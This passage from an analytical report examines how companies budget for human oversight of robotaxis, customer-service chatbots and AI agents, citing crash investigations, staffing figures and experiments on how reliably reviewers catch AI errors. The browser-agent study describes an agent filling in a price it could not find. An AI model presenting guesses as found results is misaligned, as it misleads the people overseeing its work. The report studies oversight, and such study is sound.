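Uber also had a cheaper form of oversight, a camera pointed at the operator in every test car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She spent nearly a third of her last trip looking down. A supervisor who checked ten random moments from a trip like that would have had about a 98% chance of seeing her look down at least once. A review afterwards couldn't have prevented a crash on the same trip, but it could have revealed a habit of looking down.

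Better software alone might have prevented this crash. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and Volvo's simulations suggest this braking system might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of its software started braking more than four seconds before impact. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it turned Volvo's braking back on, limited test speeds to 25 mph and put a second operator in the car again, this time with an explicit duty to watch the road.

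The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence that Uber lost useful protection when it cut supervision, but not that the second operator was the only protection it could have chosen. The NTSB did not examine how Uber accounted for its operators' wages. Uber's stated reason for the cut, to run more cars, would have applied however it accounted for those wages.

### How remote assistance works, and what Cruise disclosed

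A driverless service has nobody in the driver's seat to take over. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to an off-site agent who can see what the cameras see. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. Agents at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, handle each request, usually in seconds, and then wait for the next one from any car in the fleet. They do not watch particular cars continuously.

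In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving. Cruise told CNBC that a session began every four to five miles and that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If each car needed help 3% of the time, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy for about 60% of a shift.

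The New York Times reported a much higher staffing figure of 1.5 workers per car, but that included Cruise's wider operations staff. Vogt said remote help was already infrequent enough that reducing it further would save little money. If he was right, remote assistants were not an obvious target for cuts.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

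### Seven companies decline to answer

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Aurora, a driverless-truck company, said only that the frequency of remote help "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies count sessions differently. Waymo called its figures trade secrets, and Tesla's letter does not address frequency. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only 6% now. These percentages show what kind of help its cars request, but not how much.

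May Mobility has a point about definitions. Presto's "non-intervention" rate for its drive-through system excluded the work of off-site agents who entered the orders. A robotaxi company could count every request for remote help, only those that an agent answers, or only those that change the car's path. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, so its count of all requests would be far higher than its count of answered ones. Companies could solve this problem by publishing all three counts with their definitions.

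The letters also show that at least one company, Waymo, plans for the work by tracking requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff. This is evidence against the claim that companies forget to budget for oversight, although outsiders can't tell whether the budget is large enough. No federal standard sets a minimum, but there are proposals for federal rules on remote staff.

### Seventy seats and at least 294 workers

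Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty.

However, a business case that included only 70 salaries would cover less than a quarter of the staff needed. A week has 168 hours, so each seat staffed around the clock needs 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. Seventy seats need at least 294 full-time workers, or about one for every ten vehicles.

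The real number is probably higher, because people take breaks and holidays. At May Mobility, an agent actively works for 6 hours 55 minutes of a 7-hour-45-minute shift. With breaks in the same proportion, Waymo would need about 329 workers to keep 70 people at their screens. Allowing each worker five weeks a year for holidays, sickness and training raises the total to about 364, not counting supervisors. Longer shifts make little difference. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, three days one week and four the next. They average 42 hours a week, so each seat still requires four people.

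About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. Waymo says in its letter that it oversees them through suppliers, so it may pay some of their cost as a supplier's fee. Markey's office objects that these agents need only a Philippine driving licence and have a slower connection, with a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. Waymo replies that its software keeps control of the car throughout and that US staff handle the most complex tasks. An agent usually takes seconds to review a request and answer, so an extra tenth of a second probably matters less than the quality of the answer.

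### The case that little human help is needed

The low ratio of agents to vehicles may mean that the cars drive well. Waymo's fleet covers more than four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 340 miles and 34 rides. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen significantly as its software has improved.

Waymo's crash record supports this interpretation. By the company's own comparison, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. That reduction is large, but the miles are too few to draw strong conclusions about deaths, because US drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes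 a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Individual crashes like this deserve attention, but one crash hardly changes a rate measured over more than 100 million miles.

The record does not show whether Waymo could safely employ fewer agents, because it measures the cars and the agents together. Waymo says it expects requests per mile to keep falling and will adjust staffing accordingly. The plan is reasonable unless the remaining requests take longer to answer.

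Averages can also hide a shortage of staff when demand peaks. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. Zoox says it guards against this by monitoring how busy its agents are and taking robotaxis out of service if there aren't enough people to support them.

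Remote staff may cost too little for companies to save much by cutting them. If an agent costs $30 an hour and there are 34 rides an hour per agent, the cost is about 88 cents a ride, and dismissing a tenth of the agents would save about 9 cents a ride. Waiting times, especially the longest ones, would show whether Waymo has enough agents, but the company says only that the average response takes "a matter of seconds".

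### A wrong answer about a school bus

More human involvement does not always make a car safer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to wait. The car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

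The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says that five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause.

Markey's office rightly cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars will reject dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the incident is poor evidence against using staff overseas. The car had already stopped, so a delay of a fraction of a second is less likely to have mattered.

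Remote agents are only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year before Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo responded by updating the software of 3,067 vehicles. In the January case, though, the software had correctly stopped the car, and a remote agent's wrong answer led it to pass the bus. Hiring more agents to work the same way would not prevent this. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus, which would cost little if such questions are rare.

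### Tesla takes the monitors out of its robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. In January 2026 it began to offer some rides without one. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car directly as a last resort, which Waymo's agents don't do. Tesla's operators can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets them move a stranded car out of the way, but it can't replace a monitor in the car who sees a hazard while it is traveling at 40 mph.

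Tesla could save much more by replacing in-car monitors with remote operators than Waymo could by trimming its remote staff. Keeping a monitor in one car around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers. If Tesla shared remote operators among as many cars as Waymo does, it would need about a tenth of a worker per car. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many remote operators it has, so the actual change in staffing is unknown.

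Removing the monitors would be a sensible way to save money if they had almost nothing left to correct. Tesla could show this by publishing how often the monitors intervened in the months before it removed them, and what would probably have happened if they hadn't. Comparing crashes per mile in cars with and without monitors would also help, if the comparison accounted for where Tesla chose to run the unmonitored cars first.

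## Customer service chatbots: staff cuts, reversals and employer surveys

When a company replaces support agents with a chatbot, fewer people remain to handle the cases the bot can't and to notice its mistakes. This reduces oversight only indirectly, because most of those agents had been answering customers themselves, whereas the monitors Tesla removed from its robotaxis had been supervising software. Whether enough people remain depends on how much work the bot actually takes over, which companies have reasons to overstate.

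### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. A month later, it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the announcement, which also said that customers solved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and were as satisfied as with human agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected profit to improve by $40 million.

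Klarna still relied on a great deal of human customer service work beyond the work of 700 agents attributed to its chatbot. *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (The Star, 2025), which carries a Bloomberg interview with chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski, mentions "the few thousand human agents" to whom the company was still outsourcing work in May 2025. If two-thirds of the chats had needed 700 agents, the remaining third would need 350 at the same pace. Some of the other agents may have worked part-time, answered phones or handled disputes, and the chats the bot could not finish were probably slower.

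Accounts differ on whether anyone lost a job. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that Klarna had laid off workers. Siemiatkowski later said Klarna had only stopped using some outsourced agents, whose employers moved them to other clients. His account is hard to check from Klarna's own figures, because its payroll would not show dismissals by those employers.

### What the savings look like in the accounts

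Klarna reports customer service and operations as a single cost. The newsletter Fintech Takes drew the yearly figures from the prospectus for Klarna's share sale. The later figures come from Klarna's results for the third quarter of 2025 and its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

| Period | Cost | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $240m | $287m | −16% |
| 2024 | $203m | $240m | −15% |
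| Third quarter of 2025 | $53m | $44m | +20% |
| First half of 2026 | $112m | $102m | +10% |

The cost fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched and by $37 million in the year it launched. Something other than the assistant therefore started the decline, though the assistant may have helped it continue.

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. He could still be right even though customer service costs were rising by then, because he was comparing Klarna's spending with what it would have spent without the assistant, which nobody can observe. Klarna had 32% more active customers than a year earlier, so it was spending less on customer service for each of them.

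This was no longer true by the second quarter of 2026. Excluding items such as share awards to staff, the cost rose 18%, the same rate as the value of purchases, while the number of active customers rose only 8%. Klarna was spending about 10% more per customer. Each customer was also buying more, a weaker dollar inflated the figures slightly, and Klarna may have been paying for better service. The cost figure also includes operations other than support, so it does not isolate the assistant's effect.

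The $60 million is still a risky figure to use in a budget. Most of the saving was growth in costs that never happened, so a finance department that subtracted it from the previous year's support spending would be cutting money the company still needed.

### Klarna's return to hiring people

In the May 2025 interview, Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that the result was lower quality. He wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person. Klarna had begun to recruit agents who work from home and, like Uber drivers, log in when they want to work. It hoped they would eventually replace its outsourced agents.

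Klarna's pilot had two freelance agents, although newspapers treated it as a U-turn. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that, apart from these freelancers, it was still not replacing employees who left. It had also used outsourced agents throughout. The company mainly changed how it described good service, and perhaps how much weight it gave to cost when choosing between a bot and a person.

That admission is still unusually direct evidence that judging a project by its cost can lead a company to spend too little on people. But it concerns how managers evaluated the project, and does not show that they would have chosen differently if accountants had capitalised the agents' wages. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, offered Customer Experience Dive another explanation. She noted that the cuts coincided with preparations for the share sale and wondered how much of the saving was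 meant to impress investors.

By February 2026, Siemiatkowski was describing AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as the "VIP experience", according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers as part-time agents, and he said satisfaction with them was "through the roof". Charter, a publication about work, reported Klarna's estimate that its assistant did the work of 850 agents, almost the same number as three months earlier.

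Staff numbers have not followed his forecasts closely. In May 2025 he expected Klarna's own workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. Nine months later it was still above 3,000, and he was predicting fewer than 2,000 by 2030 (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*).

The "VIP" label suits some human customer service better than others. A company can reasonably treat a long chat about choosing a payment plan as a luxury, but when the bot wrongly tells a customer that a payment arrived, she needs somebody to correct the mistake, whether or not she is a valued customer. Siemiatkowski has said that everyone who wants a person should get one. How long ordinary customers wait for one would be a good test of that promise.

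### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, software that answers phone calls. It told staff that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August, before the cut had taken full effect, the bank reversed it and called it an "error" (Information Age, *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI*, 2026).

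The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours. Even if they spent only two-thirds of that time on calls, each call would have to last 34 minutes to keep them all busy. At eight minutes a call, the bot would have replaced ten or eleven people. The bank may have counted other savings. Weekly call records from before and after the launch would show whether the union was right about the increase.

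The bank's budget does seem to have left out work that still had to be done, at least for a few weeks. Team leaders and staff working overtime covered the shortage, so the cost moved to other lines in the bank's accounts. The bank discovered the mistake quickly because the staff knew how many calls they were taking and had a union to speak for them. Klarna's outsourced agents, who worked for other companies, had less opportunity to object.

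### A cut that lasted, and a comparison from carmaking

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made a much larger cut and has not publicly reversed it. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. It moved some of the affected workers to other jobs. IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) describes how the company was still cutting other posts, in engineering and management, in August 2026.

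Salesforce sells the AI agents it used, so it had a commercial reason to announce the cut and would find it embarrassing to undo. But its customers are businesses that pay for support and would complain if it collapsed. The cut is reasonable evidence that a company can do without a large part of its support team. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison of how long difficult cases took to resolve before and after the cut.

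By contrast, Ford said in June 2026 that it had "hired or promoted" 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected, according to Bussewitz (2026) in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, an Associated Press article. Quality control is much closer to oversight than customer service is. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) presents this as rehiring, but any engineers Ford promoted already worked there. Ford kept the tools and credits its quality gains to both AI and experienced staff.

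A carmaker such as Ford has a particular reason to correct such a mistake, because it may have to pay for a warranty repair or a recall when a faulty part gets past inspection, and it can tell from the bill which part was faulty. A company usually receives no bill when its chatbot misleads a customer who then gives up.

### What support metrics count

Support departments often judge a bot by containment, the share of contacts it closes without passing them to a person. A related measure, deflection, counts the contacts that never reach an agent. Managers multiply either number by the cost of an agent's time to estimate the saving. Mitchell argues that support teams give these cost-based measures too much weight, and that service suffers when improving them becomes the strategy.

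Suppose an ordinary contact costs $5 when an agent handles it, and three customers bring the same problem to a bot. One of them then phones, and her call takes twice the usual time because she has to explain what the bot told her.

| What happens | Contacts the bot closes | Saving on the bot's report | Cost to the phone team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot solves the problem at once | 1 | $5 | $0 |
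| The customer tries three times and gives up | 3 | $15 | $0 |
| The customer tries twice, then phones | 2 | $10 | $10 |

The best outcome for the customer produces the smallest recorded saving. In the last case, an agent could have solved the problem for $5 at the start, so the company lost $5 while the bot's report shows a $10 gain. None of the three lines includes the customers' time.

A better measure is whether each customer's problem is solved within a week or two. Repeat inquiries partly capture this, so Klarna's claimed 25% drop is more informative than its 700-agent figure. But repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up. The quality of Klarna's earlier service matters too. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski admitted the company's phone menus and help pages had not been especially good. A simple page showing whether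 a payment had arrived might have prevented some of the same contacts for much less money.

Satisfaction scores have a related weakness, because Klarna's assistant takes the easy questions and people are usually pleased with a quick answer to those. If human agents handle the hard questions and receive the same score, they may well be doing the better job. Siemiatkowski says that AI often does better on basic tasks and skilled people on complex ones. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar questions to the assistant and to human agents.

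Containment still has some use despite these faults. Many customers only want to know whether a payment has gone through, and a bot that tells them in ten seconds saves time for them and the company. Klarna reported that service costs per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025 with no drop in satisfaction, according to Customer Experience Dive. Even if the assistant caused only part of the reduction, that is a large improvement for a company with tens of millions of customers.

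### The price of one wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a rare case in which a chatbot's mistake became a recorded cost. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

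British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fare, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

A support team of 100 people earning C$50,000 each costs C$5 million a year, about the same as 6,000 such awards. A reviewer earning C$50,000 would have to prevent about 62 awards a year to cover her salary. Few passengers will go to a tribunal over C$650, so a manager who looks only at awards has almost no financial reason to employ her.

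The comparison leaves out the staff time Air Canada spent on the case, which probably cost more than the award, and the newspaper coverage around the world. A reviewer who corrected the answer would also have helped every later passenger who asked the same question, so she might need to find only one mistake that misled 62 people rather than 62 separate ones. But unless those passengers would have complained and won, the benefit goes to them and the airline's accounts show only her salary.

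### Surveys of employers

Several surveys and forecasts estimate how common reversals are, which individual company cases cannot show. Most come from firms that sell to employers. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) collects the main ones.

| Source and sample | Subject | Result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, 2,000 hiring managers | Rehiring for roles cut because of AI | About 29% had done so | Earns fees when companies hire |
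| Gartner, 321 customer service leaders, October 2025 | Cutting support staff because of AI | 20% had done so | Sells advice to such leaders |
| Gartner forecast, February 2026 | Companies that cut support staff because of AI | Half will rehire by 2027, under new job titles | As above |
| Forrester forecast, late 2025 | Layoffs attributed to AI | Half will be quietly reversed | Sells research to employers |

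Reports of Robert Half's rehiring figure differ on whom it covers. TechSpot reports 29% of surveyed companies, while Information Age reports almost one in three of a smaller group, the US and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role primarily because of AI. Managers could also count a replacement in a similar job, so the result does not mean that 29% of them asked dismissed workers to return. A manager who cut 50 posts and refilled one would count as having rehired.

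The reasons TechSpot reports include underestimating the need for human quality control (38%), finding that AI could not replace institutional knowledge (about 40%), and disappointment with the productivity gains (35%). If the 38% refers to managers who rehired, about 11% of those who cut a role because of AI later hired again partly because they needed more checking than planned. That supports the claim that budgets leave out oversight, but only for a minority, and the evidence is what managers told a recruitment firm. The 11% would also exclude managers who regretted a cut but could not afford to reverse it.

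Gartner's survey suggests that large cuts are unusual, since four-fifths of the customer service leaders surveyed had not reduced their staff because of AI. If half of the remaining fifth rehire by 2027, they will make up a tenth of the whole sample. TechSpot reports in a subheading that studies "find" rehiring or regret at up to 50% of companies that replaced workers with AI, but the 50% figures from Gartner and Forrester are predictions. The subheading also combines rehiring with regret, which an employer can express without spending any money.

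Employment records don't rely on managers to judge their own decisions. TechSpot cites data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies showing a steady recent rise in the rehiring of former staff. The records show who came back, but AI is only one of many reasons a company might lose people and later rehire them.

Employees fit other residual work around their existing duties, so it never appears as a job. In the Harvard Business Review article *How Much Time Do Your Employees Spend Botsitting?*, Hinds and Leonardi (2026) call supervising AI at work "botsitting". They argue that AI can automate hours of work each week but needs substantial human oversight, and that managers should account for this hidden labour. Hinds has led a research institute at Glean, which sells AI tools to employers, although a company selling AI has little obvious reason to exaggerate how much supervision AI needs.

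Accounting for the time employees spend checking AI's work can change a staffing decision. Suppose 100 employees each save six hours a week with AI but spend two of those hours checking its work. A manager who counts only the six hours will conclude that the company can do without 15 people on a 40-hour week, but the net saving of four hours per employee is equivalent to only ten. If the manager cuts 15 jobs, the remaining employees will have to work longer or check less, and the budget will not show which they do.

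### Which cases reach the news

*AI Layoffs Backfire* (Puri, 2026) describes many companies reversing their staff cuts, but Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common this is. A reversal makes a good news story because it has a confident announcement, a failure and an apology. A company whose chatbot works well enough gives reporters nothing new to write about after the first announcement. The successes that get publicity often come from companies like Salesforce, which have a product to sell.

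Some companies also reverse failed staff cuts without announcing it. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that managers prefer this because shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts. If Gartner is right that companies will refill the jobs under new titles, even a careful reader of job advertisements could miss the rehiring.

Reports of staff cuts also change as people repeat them. Information Age lists IBM among the companies that rehired after "cutting 8,000 workers" in 2023. That year, IBM's chief executive had actually described a pause in hiring for back-office jobs, about 7,800 of which he thought AI could replace over five years. Reporting the pause as a mass layoff made IBM's later hiring look like a reversal.

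### Poor service and danger

Most of the harm in these cases is inconvenience. Leggett said customers complained that Klarna's assistant gave generic answers and had trouble with complicated questions. Such problems give customers a reason to shop elsewhere, but a company may decide that cheaper service is worth losing a few of them. Moffatt lost several hundred dollars and got the money back. None of these cases includes evidence that a customer suffered serious harm because a company had cut its support staff.

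The same cut could be dangerous where the support line is a safeguard. A bank may have only minutes to stop a payment that a customer has just sent to a fraudster. A gas supplier takes calls about leaks, and a pharmacy may hear from someone who has taken the wrong dose.

Companies can protect callers with urgent problems without keeping the whole support team. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 contacts a week, of which 500 are urgent. If the bot sends 2,000 possible emergencies straight to trained staff, and each takes ten minutes, the bank needs about 333 staff hours a week, or roughly nine people before allowing for breaks and night shifts. The bot can still handle the other 98,000 contacts. Before cutting staff, the bank could test this by placing realistic fraud reports among ordinary messages and measuring how many reach a person and how long it takes to freeze the account.

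## Experiments and field measurements of how well people check AI

The earlier refund example assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the decisions they read. Researchers can measure this detection rate by giving people outputs that contain known errors. A company can shrink its oversight budget in several ways, and each may affect the checking differently:

- review fewer items;
- allow less time for each item;
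- have each person supervise more systems;
- hire less expert reviewers;
- respond to problems more slowly.

Reviewing fewer items lowers the review rate, and a manager can easily calculate the result. The other cuts may lower the detection rate, or give errors more time to do harm, without changing any number normally found in a budget.

### Sustained attention and rare errors

Bainbridge noted that people cannot effectively watch a display for long when little happens on it. Research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) found that people also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer.

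In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images often miss targets that rarely appear. People who rarely find a target become more likely to answer that nothing is there, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Training does not remove the problem. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on when AI systems should pass decisions to people, cites a 2013 study by Wolfe's group in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

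*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew what share of the images showed cancerous cells. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting strengthens the majority's answer and here the majority was wrong. Voting reduced misses when cancerous cells made up a quarter or more of the images. A company that pays for extra reviewers on each item may therefore gain nothing if the errors are rare and hard to see.

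Better design can help in cases where adding people doesn't. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. One unlabelled image in five showed a cancerous cell. Groups of nine people voting yes or no missed about 28% of these. When people gave probabilities instead, and the researchers corrected the answers using images with known diagnoses, the groups still needed nine judgments per image, but they missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on only about 3% of the healthy ones.

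Cancerous cells were far more common in these experiments than errors are in a refund system that is wrong 1% of the time. If the pattern holds at such low rates, improving the AI will make its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

### Less time for each item

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it is

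detection rate = 1 − e^(−minutes spent ÷ average minutes needed to find an error)

where e is about 2.718. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes of checking catches 86% of errors and five minutes catches 63%. Suppose a company halves a budget that paid for ten minutes on every output. It could check half the outputs for ten minutes each and catch 43% of all errors, or check everything for five minutes and catch 63%. Shorter reviews do less damage here because the early minutes find the most. But the formula leaves out the time a reviewer needs to understand an output before finding anything wrong with it, so it overstates what very short reviews catch.

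Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people completing six small programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed just 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

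Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This is only limited evidence for longer reviews, because repairing a defect takes time and the researchers did not assign different time limits. Professional developers also rely on automatic checks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, most of them at Microsoft. The developers aimed for "efficient, not perfect, oversight", for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

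An obvious failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

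A pathology experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) varied time pressure. Hurried participants relied more on AI advice, and when the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell by more than time pressure alone would explain. But hurrying seemed to reduce overall accuracy less with AI advice than without it. Someone who measured only overall accuracy could therefore conclude that the hurry was harmless, even though reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

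A company may record skipped checking as a gain in productivity. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other approves the draft after six. In a time study, the second analyst would appear to save 28 minutes more than the first. If the company booked a saving based on that study, the amount would include the cost of the check that the second analyst skipped.

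Lijo also ran an experiment with an AI reviewer instead of people. When told that the drafting AI made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate.

### Less expert reviewers

A less experienced reviewer may do almost as well as an expert when the AI is right, but fall further behind when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Before rating each one, they saw a suggestion they believed came from an AI system.

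| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the least experienced readers were less than three percentage points less accurate than the most experienced. When it was wrong, the gap was almost 26 points. If an AI system were wrong in only 1% of cases, average accuracy would barely reflect the loss from hiring less experienced readers. The exact figures may not apply to a clinic, because the researchers simulated the AI. They made its first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

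More expert programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects in the programming experiment. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner group had only six members and the advanced group seven. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so it may not make up for a lack of programming expertise.

A second reader can catch some of the errors the first one misses. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom whose journalists used an AI tool to make short news videos. An editor attributed 11 of 15 major errors to the tool. The journalists had accepted these 11 errors and included them when filming. The count leaves out any errors the journalists caught, so it doesn't give their detection rate.

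### Supervising agents through long tasks

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent had estimated a price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Nobody supervised one task at a time for comparison, so the study cannot show how much harm the divided attention did.

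The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. Its 12 participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. They caught 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they took longer. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between kinds of summary.

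For the third study, the researchers built a new display around requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

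When participants caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. A company could reasonably count that as a saving, since detection did not fall, though the sample was so small that the study could easily have missed a change. But when participants missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. That confidence would make them less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, and a legal rule that only requires a person to approve the answer would not help.

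Slow supervision matters most when errors build on one another. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a one-hour task, that would mean an error after about 11 minutes that became visible about 40 minutes later.

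In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A person watching throughout might have acted on it. Someone who looked only at the end would often have had to do more than restore the agent's own earlier state, which would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often a faster response would prevent one.

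### READY: how much review a system needs

A company that reviews only the riskiest cases, as in the refund example, has to decide how many to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how much review a particular AI system needs. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audit cases. Each case is a question about a patient's record, such as whether a kidney injury followed a scan. The system gives an answer and its level of confidence.

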